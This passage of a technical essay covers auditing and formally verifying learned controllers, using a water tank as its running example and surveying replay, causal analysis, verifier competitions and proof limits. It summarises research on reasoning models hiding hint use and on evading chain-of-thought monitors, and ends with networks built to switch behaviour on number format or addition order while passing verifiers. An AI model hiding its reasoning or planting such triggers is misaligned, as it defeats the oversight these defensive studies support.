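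SGLang's mode also slows down users who do not need it. When one of eleven simultaneous requests required a repeatable answer, throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. LLM-42 reached 911 in the same situation. It generates text at full speed, then recomputes that request's tokens in fixed-size blocks and returns to the last matching token if any differ.

CoRun instead processes each user's prompt separately. It then generates answers in batches, but pads every batch with dummy entries to a fixed size so other users' requests cannot change how the software splits the sums. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's deterministic mode, but padding wastes computation when few people are using the server. Zhao and colleagues support their guarantee with a mathematical argument and a test in which all the outputs matched. The test is weak evidence because it generated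 at most eight tokens per prompt, and the Feynman answers did not diverge until the 103rd token.

Replay can fail even when a setting is labelled "deterministic". *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested such modes in vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch size, the way the software divided up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier results. All four configurations produced mismatches in every kind of test with one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but three of the four passed everything with another, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers' own program, which has a machine-checked proof of determinism, passed all 5,488 comparisons but ran slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. Owners can find such problems by replaying some ordinary decisions before an incident occurs.

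Another approach is to let the outputs vary and record the conditions that affect them. Cankaya lists five: the GPU model, the exact weights, how the work is divided among GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size normally changes during operation, and recording it adds one whole number per step to the log. With this information, Cankaya's emulator reproduced a GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, matching all 71 million intermediate values in one part of a language model. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduced GPU matrix multiplication exactly on an ordinary processor. An investigator may need to use a different processor if the original machine is obsolete, damaged, or owned by the company under investigation.

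For a busy system, an auditor can replay a random sample of its decisions. If a company has falsified a fraction *p* of its records, a sample of *k* has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of containing at least one falsified record. With *p* at 0.1% and *k* at 3,200, the chance is about 96%. Sampling works well for routine checks but not for investigating a single incident, which requires replaying the particular decisions that led to it.

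Small controllers avoid most of these drawbacks. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) describes a small network that gave bit-for-bit equivalent predictions on two kinds of microcontroller. The tank's pump controller has ten minutes for each decision, so it has time to add its numbers in a fixed order on a single processor core. Designers can also use whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the available digits. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that this method gave identical results on different hardware, even for a large language model. Converting a trained network to whole numbers changes it slightly, so engineers should convert it before they test it.

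### What would have changed the outcome

Suppose that on another night the tank stood at 7 metres at 22:00. The forecast predicted a demand of 0.3 metres in every step, but the town drew only 0.1. The network pumped 0.3 to match the forecast, so the level rose by 0.2 metres a step and passed the 9-metre limit at 23:50. To find out whether the forecast made the difference, an investigator can run a counterfactual test:

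1. Simulate the night as recorded, and check that the simulated tank also passes 9 metres at 23:50.
2. Replace the forecast with the true demand, taken from the flow meter on the outlet, and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the network for one step, calculate the new level from *h* + *u* − *d*, and give the network that level in the next step.
4. Continue to the end of the night and compare the levels.

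With a forecast of 0.1, the network pumps 0.1 and the tank stays at 7 metres. Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the investigator used the recorded levels instead, the network's input would show the tank still filling after the network had cut the pumping.

The result shows that, for this network and this demand, the tank would not have overfilled if the forecast had been right. Halpern (2015) notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that courts use this "but-for" test. The tank also stays within its limits if the investigator keeps the bad forecast but switches the pump off whenever the level is 8.7 metres or higher, so the network's failure to respond to a nearly full tank was also a cause. That failure is probably the better one to fix, because some forecasts will always be wrong. The test does not show why the forecast was wrong or who should answer for it.

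The but-for test can fail when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the outcome, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose the gauge had also stuck at 5 metres, and the network pumps 0.3 whenever the level reads 5 or less, whatever the forecast. The tank would still overflow if only the forecast or only the gauge were corrected. By the but-for test, neither fault was a cause, although correcting both would have kept the tank at 7 metres.

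*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that covers such cases. It requires a set of changes that would have altered the outcome, with no unnecessary members. Each member of a set of size *n* gets a "degree of responsibility" of 1/*n*, so here the forecast and the gauge get a half each. This number measures causal influence, not blame.

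A related problem is preemption, where a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. In the standard example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, so her throw caused the break even though the bottle would have broken without it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes Halpern's solution, which is to hold some facts as they actually were during the test. The investigator removes Suzy's throw while keeping fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, and the bottle stays intact. At a waterworks, a timer might have started the pump if the network had not. An investigator can apply the same test there only if the log records which one sent the command.

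Elimelech and colleagues also ask whether a suspected cause would have been enough by itself. They simulated a car steered by a neural network, which crashed on a track full of obstacles. They then searched for a set of obstacles that would reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track. The equivalent test at the tank is to add only the bad forecast to an ordinary night. The number of possible combinations doubles with each recorded channel and reaches 2^50, about a quadrillion, for fifty channels, so the researchers also developed a faster, approximate search.

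A follow-up by some of the same researchers considers how large a change would have been needed. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, found that this guided the search for explanations better than counting changed inputs. The size of the change is also useful to engineers. From 22:00 to 06:00 the tank's controller makes 48 decisions, and the tank has 2 metres to spare. If demand stays at 0.1, a forecast that is too high by 2/48, or about 0.04 metres per step, will bring the tank just to its limit by morning. An engineer can compare that margin with the forecasting service's usual errors.

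### Explaining the computation

Feature attribution, a common way to explain a network's output, gives each input a share of the credit, but different methods can divide it differently. On the night with two faults, the network pumped 0.3, which was 0.2 more than usual. One method restores one input at a time to its usual value and measures the effect, which is zero for both the forecast and the gauge. Another, the Shapley method, introduces the faults in every possible order and averages the effect of each. Whichever fault comes first adds 0.2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.1. Both calculations are correct, but an investigator who saw only the first might conclude that neither input mattered.

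Some attributions barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, which should change the highlighted areas. The areas changed with some methods but stayed much the same with guided backpropagation. An owner can try this simple check on any attribution tool before relying on it.

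Language models can write out their reasoning, which looks more like an explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%, so a reader usually would not have learned what had changed the answer. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may have different rates.

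A model can use a hint without much reasoning, so the experiment may understate the value of written reasoning on harder tasks. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that if a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps, those steps are part of the computation, and the model has difficulty hiding what it is doing. An investigator should therefore give more weight to the written steps of a long calculation than to a reason attached to a quick recommendation.

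An explanation can also be useful without being complete. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider it infeasible to understand a learned component's internal workings thoroughly, but they include explanations among the ways to reduce how much an owner has to trust such a component. If an engineer learns that the pump network follows the forecast even when the tank is nearly full, she can correct the fault without knowing which weights produce it. An explanation is of little use as evidence unless it makes a prediction that can be tested. She can test this one by changing the tank level from 7 metres to 8.8 and running the network again; if the output changes, the explanation is wrong.

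### When the model that acted no longer exists

All these methods need the network that made the decision. A controller that keeps learning in service may replace its weights after every step, so the network that acted at 03:50 would be gone by 04:00. Saving a copy after every update takes little storage for a small network. Ten thousand weights of 4 bytes each take up 40 kB, and 144 copies a day come to about 2.1 GB a year. For a model with 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each, the same schedule would produce 2.3 TB a day.

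The owner of a large model could instead save an occasional copy, along with all the data, settings and random draws that went into later updates. An investigator would then repeat the training from the last copy. This is harder than replaying a decision, because each update starts from the result of the one before, so a rounding difference can carry forward. Training software is also more likely to add numbers in an unpredictable order, as Cankaya points out, though deterministic alternatives exist. If the owner logged a hash of the weights after each update, the investigator can tell whether she has rebuilt the network exactly.

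Continued learning also means that a failure may be caused by old data. Suppose a faulty gauge reported low levels for a week in March, and the network learned from them to pump too hard. In June it overfills the tank. Every input that night is correct, so correcting June's inputs would not reveal the cause. The investigator would have to start with the February version of the network, retrain it without the bad week, and see whether it still overfills the tank in June. If the training involves random draws, she should repeat it several times, since a single result could be due to chance.

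That test is impossible if the company has kept only the June weights. A designer can make the job much easier by letting a separate copy of the network learn while the one that runs the pump stays fixed. If engineers install new weights once a month, the company has only twelve versions a year to keep.

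## What can be proved about a learned component

Replay can show what a network did with the inputs it received on one particular night. Before installing a network, an engineer needs to know what it would do with any input it might receive. Even two inputs can take infinitely many combinations of values, so testing a million of them leaves the values in between unchecked. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover a whole range of inputs at once.

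### The verification problem

A network computes a function *f*. An engineer chooses a set of inputs, *D*, and a set of permitted outputs, *P*, and a program known as a verifier tries to prove or refute the following property:

for every *x* in *D*, *f*(*x*) is in *P*.

An input in *D* whose output lies outside *P* is a counterexample, and a single one refutes the property.

For the tank's network, *D* might contain every level *h* from 1 to 9 metres and every forecast from 0.1 to 0.3. The tank must not pass 9 metres in the next step even if demand is only 0.1, and must not drop below 1 metre even if demand is 0.3. The pumping *u* is therefore acceptable when

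1.3 ≤ *h* + *u* ≤ 9.1.

The network that overfilled the tank on a false forecast fails this test. At 9 metres with a forecast of 0.3 it pumped 0.3, so the sum was 9.3, and a verifier could have found this counterexample before anyone installed the network. The tank was low at 06:00 because of a forecast of zero, which lies outside *D*, so even a correct proof would not have covered that night. An engineer who had included zero in *D* would have learned of the problem.

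Engineers can state other kinds of properties in the same form. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties specified for these networks concern robustness, meaning that small changes in the sensor readings must not change the estimate much. Others concern monotonicity, meaning that shifting an input in one direction must never move the output the wrong way. For the tank, a sensible monotonicity property is that a higher level never leads to more pumping.

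### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

Some useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studies a quick check for classifiers, which choose the category with the highest score. Suppose the winning score leads the runner-up by *m*, and that the lead can shrink by at most *L* for each unit of change in the input. No change smaller than *ε* can then alter the winner if

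*m* > *L* × *ε*.

With a lead of 2, an *L* of 5 and an *ε* of 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the classification is safe. If *L* were 8, the check would fail, but the classification might still be safe because *L* is usually an overestimate. The check takes milliseconds per input. Murray checked a test set of 500,000 items with a version that also allows for rounding errors.

Other programs search for counterexamples, which can refute a property, but a failed search does not prove it. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 competition, reports a property as true when its samples and local searches find no violation, and its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". On 1,080 questions about sentence classifiers, the organisers counted 403 of its answers as wrong when they allowed a small tolerance for rounding. An owner who is told that a network has been "verified"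 should find out whether the method was sound.

### Why exact answers can take so long

Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

If an engineer knows which neurons are on (passing a positive number) and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can check it quickly. But *n* neurons have 2^*n* possible on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons.

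Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but finding one can be as hard as solving any of a large family of difficult problems, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. One member of the family is 3-SAT, in which a formula consists of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. A network can encode such a formula as follows:

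1. Each input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not *c*" becomes 1 − *c*.
2. For each clause, a neuron computes ReLU(1 − *s*), where *s* is the sum of the clause's three terms. The result is 0 if at least one term is true and 1 if none is.
3. For each input *x* between 0 and 1, two more neurons compute ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1). This is zero only if *x* is exactly 0 or 1, so it rules out values such as one half.
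4. One output adds up the results of step 2, and another adds up those of step 3.

The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes both outputs zero. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

The proof concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. Even networks made from 3-SAT formulas are manageable at moderate sizes. The 2025 competition included 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each, and three of the seven tools settled them all. Two others, PyRAT and nnenum, proved only 9 of the 50 properties that were true. An owner should expect a verifier to sometimes run out of time on a property that another verifier might settle.

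### Bounds for a network of two neurons

Verifiers avoid checking every pattern by calculating bounds on the output. A network with two neurons is enough to show how:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), with *x* from −1 to 1.

Suppose the property is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates a lower and an upper bound on the value at each point in the network. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and the sum of the two outputs lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which no value of *x* produces.

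Splitting the inputs at zero solves the problem. When *x* is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off and the second outputs between 0 and 1, so *y* is between 0 and 1. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and the first outputs between 0 and 1, so *y* is again between 0 and 1. Since *y* is at most 1 on both halves, it never exceeds 1.5.

Linear bound propagation can prove the property without splitting, because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on *x*. If a neuron's input *z* lies between −*a* and *b*, where *a* and *b* are positive, two straight lines enclose its output:

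*αz* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *b*(*z* + *a*)/(*a* + *b*), for any *α* from 0 to 1.

Here *a* and *b* are both 1, so the first neuron outputs at most (*x* + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds these, *x* cancels and *y* is at most 1.

The slope *α* of the lower line also matters. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the lower bound on *y* is *x*, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, *x* cancels again and the bound is 0, which is exact. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, adjusts these slopes automatically to tighten the bounds.

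### Branch and bound

Linear bounds can still be too loose. The function *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is zero for negative *x*, rises to 0.5 and then stays flat, like a pump command that levels off at a maximum. For *x* from −1 to 1, the best upper bound these lines can give is 0.75. The verifier can tighten this to 0.5 by splitting the range at zero. On the left, *y* is 0. On the right, the first neuron outputs *x*, and a lower bound with slope 1 on the second neuron's output gives *y* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5.

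Branch and bound repeats this process automatically:

1. Calculate bounds on the output over the whole of *D*. If they lie inside *P*, the property is true.
2. Otherwise, search for a counterexample. If the search finds one, the property is false.
3. If neither step settles the matter, split the problem in two. The verifier can halve the range of an input, or treat the cases "this neuron is on" and "this neuron is off" separately.
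4. Repeat these steps on each part. The property is true once the verifier has proved it for every part.

Fixing a neuron as on or off removes the gap between its upper and lower linear bounds. In the worst case, the verifier fixes every neuron and is left with exact linear formulas, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. Splitting inputs works well for a controller with only a few inputs, but splitting neurons is usually more practical for an image classifier with thousands.

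### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers set in training). The five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for different advisories, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for it. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower.

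Later researchers checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. Each counterexample is a specific encounter between two aircraft that engineers can examine.

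The same results roughly indicate how much branching contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, uses linear bounds without branching and proved 54 of the 139 true properties. α,β-CROWN uses the same software library for its bounds, adds branch and bound, and proved all 139.

### What the competition shows about current tools

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation must produce a valid counterexample. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a set of related instances) scores 100.

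| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Benchmarks, regular and extended | 16 and 9 | 24 and 6 |
| First place, regular track | α,β-CROWN, 1,566.9 points | α,β-CROWN, 2,344.0 points |
| Second place | NeuralSAT, 1,430.2 | Vibecheck, 2,278.6 |
| Third place | PyRAT, 1,228.4 | PyRAT, 1,813.6 |
| Regular questions the winner settled | 2,575 of 2,699 (95%) | 3,164 of 3,373 (94%) |

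The winner's overall share of questions settled is inflated because 1,080 of the questions each year concern two small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. Without those questions, α,β-CROWN's share in 2025 falls to 92%. Some benchmarks are much harder. Of 200 questions about medium-sized image classifiers, α,β-CROWN settled 64.5% in 2025 and 80% in 2026.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about the largest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, though some of those questions allowed only a single pixel to change. It settled only 62.5% of the questions about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers use operations that are harder to enclose with straight lines, and the designers of that benchmark had also removed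 the easy questions. An owner will learn more about whether a network is verifiable by trying a verifier on it than by counting its parameters.

Verifiers also make mistakes. One 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 false properties with well-hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as true and CORA 18. In 2026 the organisers penalised 94 of NeuralSAT's answers and one of α,β-CROWN's. These penalties covered missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Some disagreements in 2025 arose because rounding made a counterexample work on one computer and fail on another. The organisers eventually aim to require tools to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

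Until then, an owner can compare the answers of two verifiers from different teams. Writing a second verifier has become easier. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers penalised none of its answers in the regular track.

Designers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained with this aim. One network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that its answers on 66.0% were both correct and robust to small changes in the image. A wider version was correct on 85.4%, but the proven share fell to 60.3%, and the share of checks that ran out of time rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. The wider network may be just as robust, but there is less proof of it. For a controller in an essential service, losing about two points of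 accuracy to raise the proven share by about six could be worthwhile.

### Predictions for a power grid

One of the benchmarks comes from power grids. Grid operators solve a problem called AC optimal power flow to find generator settings that meet demand cheaply within physical limits. A network can predict the solution much faster than a conventional solver, but its prediction may break those limits. The benchmark's networks have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters, and their inputs are the loads on the grid. Its designers, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, chose four kinds of limit:

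- The power entering each point in the grid must balance the power leaving it.
- The flow on each line must stay within the line's thermal limits.
- Each generator's output must stay within its range.
- The voltage must stay within its range.

A verifier has to show that the worst violation stays below a threshold for every load close to a given one. The designers added the sines, cosines and squares in the power flow formulas to the network as extra layers, which makes the problem harder than one with ReLU neurons alone.

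In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 63 of the 69 questions (91.3%), with 58 proofs and 5 counterexamples. PyRAT, the next best of the sound tools, settled 39. The designers had set the questions so that a simple search for violations would fail, so an operator relying on that search would have missed all five counterexamples.

The 58 proofs are weaker evidence about a real grid. The designers adjusted the thresholds and the range of loads based on how easily the search found violations, and they acknowledge that their changes in load do not exactly match physical laws. An operator would have to take the thresholds from the equipment's ratings before seeing how well the network performs. The proofs also concern single predictions, whereas a controller's decisions affect its later inputs.

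### Following the control loop

VNN-COMP covers neural networks on their own. Sasaki and colleagues describe a related competition, ARCH-COMP, that covers networks inside a control loop. Four tools entered ARCH-COMP's neural network category in 2026.

Verifiers commonly calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in after a given number of steps. The verifier starts from all permitted initial states, applies every permitted disturbance, checks that the resulting set contains no unsafe state, and then repeats the calculation from that set. Exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the verifier uses a larger, simpler set that encloses the exact one.

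Suppose engineers retrain the tank's network so that, whatever the forecast, it pumps

*u* = 0.2 + 0.1 × (5 − *h*)

between 3 and 7 metres, with the pump at full power below that range and off above it. Let the tank start anywhere between 4 and 6 metres. The pumping is then between 0.1 and 0.3, and so is demand. Simple intervals put the next level between 3.8 and 6.2 metres. If the verifier continues in this way, the calculated range extends beyond the limits of 1 and 9 metres by the eleventh step, and the proof fails.

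The trouble is the same as with the two neurons. The intervals allow the network to pump hardest when the tank is fullest, although it does the opposite. Substituting the formula for *u* restores the connection:

*h*(next) = 0.9*h* + 0.7 − *d*.

From 4 metres the level cannot fall below 3.6 + 0.4 = 4 metres, and from 6 metres it cannot rise above 5.4 + 0.6 = 6 metres. A level that starts between 4 and 6 metres therefore stays in that range indefinitely. Without a range that the level cannot leave, a reachability proof covers only the steps the verifier has calculated, such as the 144 in a day.

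### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety for unlimited time without following the system step by step. It is a function *B* that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. If *F*(*x*, *d*) is the state that follows *x* under disturbance *d*, then *B* must meet three conditions:

1. *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
2. *B*(*x*) > 0 for every unsafe state.
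3. If *B*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *B*(*F*(*x*, *d*)) ≤ 0 for every permitted *d*.

The system starts where *B* is zero or negative and can never leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

For the tank, *B*(*h*) = |*h* − 5| − 4 works. It is zero or negative exactly when the level is between 1 and 9 metres, so any starting level in that range meets the first condition, and the second also holds. The third is the inequality from the start of this section, 1.3 ≤ *h* + *u* ≤ 9.1. With the retrained network, *h* + *u* ranges from 1.4, when the tank is at 1 metre, to 9, when it is at 9 metres, so the condition holds. A question about unlimited time has become a question about one step, which an ordinary verifier can settle. (A guard can enforce the same inequality on a network that fails it.)

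Most systems need a more complicated *B*. A train at full speed ten metres before a stop signal cannot brake in time, so *B* must already be positive there, even though the train has not yet passed the signal. The boundary depends on speed, distance, gradient and braking power. Finding a formula for it by hand is difficult, so researchers sometimes train a second network to act as the certificate.

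A network trained as a certificate still needs a proof. The competition's *cersyve* benchmark contains such networks for control tasks with two to six state variables. In 2026, 6 of its 12 questions had counterexamples, so those networks did not meet the conditions they were supposed to guarantee. Infrastructure can easily have more variables than this. The simulated D-Town water system has seven tanks, and the level of each is a variable.

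### Lyapunov functions

A barrier certificate shows only that a system stays out of unsafe states. To show that it also settles at a target state, engineers use a Lyapunov function *V*. This function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step until the system reaches the target. If *V* decreases throughout the region where it is below some value *c*, a system that starts in that region stays there and approaches the target.

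If demand is constant at 0.2, the retrained network shrinks the tank level's distance from 5 metres by 10% per step while the level is between 3 and 7 metres. *V*(*h*) = |*h* − 5| is therefore a Lyapunov function on that range, and the distance falls to a tenth of its starting value after 22 steps. *V* is also the two-neuron network from earlier, with *x* equal to *h* − 5, which makes it a very small neural Lyapunov function. If demand varies between 0.1 and 0.3, the level may not settle at 5 metres, but the reachability proof still guarantees that it stays between 4 and 6 metres once it is in that range.

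In 2025 the verification tool α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions in a benchmark on neural Lyapunov functions for a small drone, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues report that a new technique in the tool can cut the running time for such questions by more than half by discarding parts of the problem that cannot contain a counterexample. The benchmark models the drone's physics with a small neural network, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that model is accurate.

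### Combining proofs about parts of a system

A complete installation also includes sensors, conventional software and surroundings that are hard to describe mathematically. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) write in *ScenicProver* that full verification of such systems has proved intractable, partly because retraining one component can invalidate the whole analysis. They instead give each component a contract stating what it guarantees under certain assumptions. Engineers then prove some contracts, test others, and use formal rules to combine the results.

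One example is a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. It measures the distance to the car in front with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the median of the three readings. The makers of the radar and the laser guarantee their accuracy under stated conditions, but the camera has no guarantee. If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within a metre, the median is too, whatever the camera reports, because the median always lies between the radar and laser readings or equals one of them.

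When both guarantees apply, this proof removes the need to test the distance measurement, so the researchers could use their simulations to test other conditions, such as rain and snow. With the same amount of computing, they obtained a stronger guarantee than by testing the car as a whole. The guarantee is still probabilistic because part of it relies on simulations. A waterworks could use the same argument by fitting three level gauges to a tank and giving the network their median reading, which would protect the network against a single stuck gauge.

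## Where a proof stops

A verifier proves a property of a mathematical object. To conclude from the proof that a waterworks is safe, an engineer also needs four premises:

1. The specification captures what matters.
2. The model of the plant and its surroundings is right.
3. The network that runs is the one in the proof.
4. The inputs that occur lie inside the set that the proof covers.

If any of these is false, the tank can run dry even though the proof contains no mistake.

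### What the specification leaves out

The tank's specification requires only that the level stay between 1 and 9 metres. When demand is steady at 0.2 metres per step, a network can satisfy the specification by switching the pump between full power and off, which moves the level between 5 and 5.2 metres. The pump then starts 72 times a day, which wears out the motor and wastes the energy that the network was supposed to save. A verifier would report no violation, because the specification doesn't limit pump starts.

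A specification that only forbids things has a further gap. A pump that never runs satisfies "the level must not pass 9 metres" for ever. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, therefore asks for two bounds on a system's behaviour:

*required* ⊆ *possible* ⊆ *permitted*.

The system must be able to perform every required behaviour and no behaviour that isn't permitted. For the tank, the required behaviours would include refilling from 1 metre.

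Engineers can repair both of these specifications by adding a line, but some requirements cannot be stated formally. The condition "the network's output is below 0.4" is an inequality about one number, but to formalize "the camera image shows a person", somebody would have to define which arrays of pixels show a person. A waterworks might need that condition if a camera has to stop an intake gate from opening while somebody is in the channel. Even a small greyscale image, 100 pixels by 100, consists of 10,000 numbers. Designers train a network to recognize people because nobody has a formula that picks out the images containing a person, who may be crouching, half hidden or blurred by rain. They could use a second network as the definition, but a proof would then show only that the two networks agree.

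Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image *x*\* whose label they know and prove that the network gives the same label to every image *x* with

‖*x* − *x*\*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Local robustness is easy to state because it is defined only in terms of pixels, but it is a weak substitute. Murray used an *ε* of 0.3 for a network that reads handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and ordinary Euclidean distance. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves the image by a distance of 1, which is already outside the range the proof covers. A person who takes one step to the left changes far more pixels. Local robustness also does not require the label to be correct. A network that labels every image "empty channel" is perfectly robust, but it would open the gate even with a person in the channel. The property does give an owner some protection against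 slight sensor noise and against an attacker who can make only very small changes to an image.

### When the plant differs from its model

The barrier certificate for the retrained pump network relies on the inequality 1.3 ≤ *h* + *u*, where *u* is the water that the pump actually adds. The proof assumed that the pump delivers whatever the network commands, but a worn pump might add only 0.25 metres per step at full power. At a level of 1 metre, the network commands 0.4, which would give a sum of 1.4. The actual sum is 1.25, so the condition fails. If demand stays at 0.3, the level falls from 3 metres to the lower limit in 6 hours and 40 minutes, even with the pump at full power throughout.

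The model can also be wrong by being too coarse. It describes the level only once every ten minutes. If the tank starts a step at exactly 1 metre and the town draws all of its 0.3 metres in the first five minutes, the pump has added only 0.2 by then and the level is 0.9. By the next reading it is back up to 1.1. The proof is correct about every reading, and the tank still broke its limit. (An engineer could avoid this by keeping a margin of 0.3 metres inside each limit.)

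For processes more complicated than a tank, engineers often fit the model to data. If they judge it by its average error, they can miss a large error on a single step. A model of the tank that is wrong by 1 millimetre on 9,999 steps and by 50 centimetres on the step when a main bursts has an average error of about 1 millimetre. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of learned models of this kind, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. Errors can also enter through the observations, the system's memory, the planning or later updates.

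### Inputs that the proof did not cover

A contractor replaces the tank's gauge with one that reports in centimetres, and nobody changes the software. A level of 4.70 metres now reaches the network as 470. The proof covered levels from 1 to 9, so it does not apply to this input. The retrained network switches the pump off when the input is above 7, so it would leave the pump off until only 7 centimetres of water remained.

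With only a few numeric inputs, this premise is the easiest of the four to secure. Ordinary software can reject any reading outside the proved range, or the engineer can widen the range to every value the gauge can send and prove something about those too. Images are harder because every array of valid pixels passes a range check. Robustness proofs cover only images very close to the ones tested, and the camera will almost never produce one of those. Murray's check is fast enough to run on each new image as it arrives, so an owner could send the failures to a person, but a pass would show only that the label is stable.

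### The network in the proof and the network that runs

The simplest way to break the remaining premise is to install the wrong file, which a comparison of hashes would reveal. But even with the right file, the computation in the machine differs from the one in the proof. Verifiers reason about a network *f* that computes with real numbers, whereas a computer rounds as it goes. Szász and colleagues treat the deployed network as a separate object, *r*, which depends on the environment *E*: the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. Where that order varies from run to run, *r* gives a set of possible outputs for a single input. The property that an owner needs is then

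for every *x* in *D* and every *z* in *r*(*x*, *E*), *z* is acceptable.

They call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for *f*, and practically sound if those proofs hold for *r*. They claim that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, and that no verifier they know of is practically sound in general.

Interval bounds, which round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, always contain the exact real-number result. They also contain the computer's result if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the computer. If the orders differ, the researchers prove that the computer's result falls outside the interval for some inputs. Sorting the numbers by size first does not help. The researchers suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, which would make a verifier that covers every order very slow.

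The researchers also built networks to exploit the gap. They started from a network that classifies handwritten digits and added a small component that switches the network's behaviour depending on the machine's number format or order of addition. The altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in an ordinary environment and 0.11% in one that triggered the switch. The switch required no special input. One of the networks, running on a GPU with the common PyTorch software, was right 98.11% of the time when it processed ten images together and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

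Eight verifiers then checked the altered networks in ten set-ups. One of the verifiers was β-CROWN, a method used in the competition winner α,β-CROWN. A set-up passed if it certified none of 100 test images.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Set-ups that passed, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Number format (32-bit or 64-bit) | 0 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 4 |
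| Order of addition, hardest | 0 |

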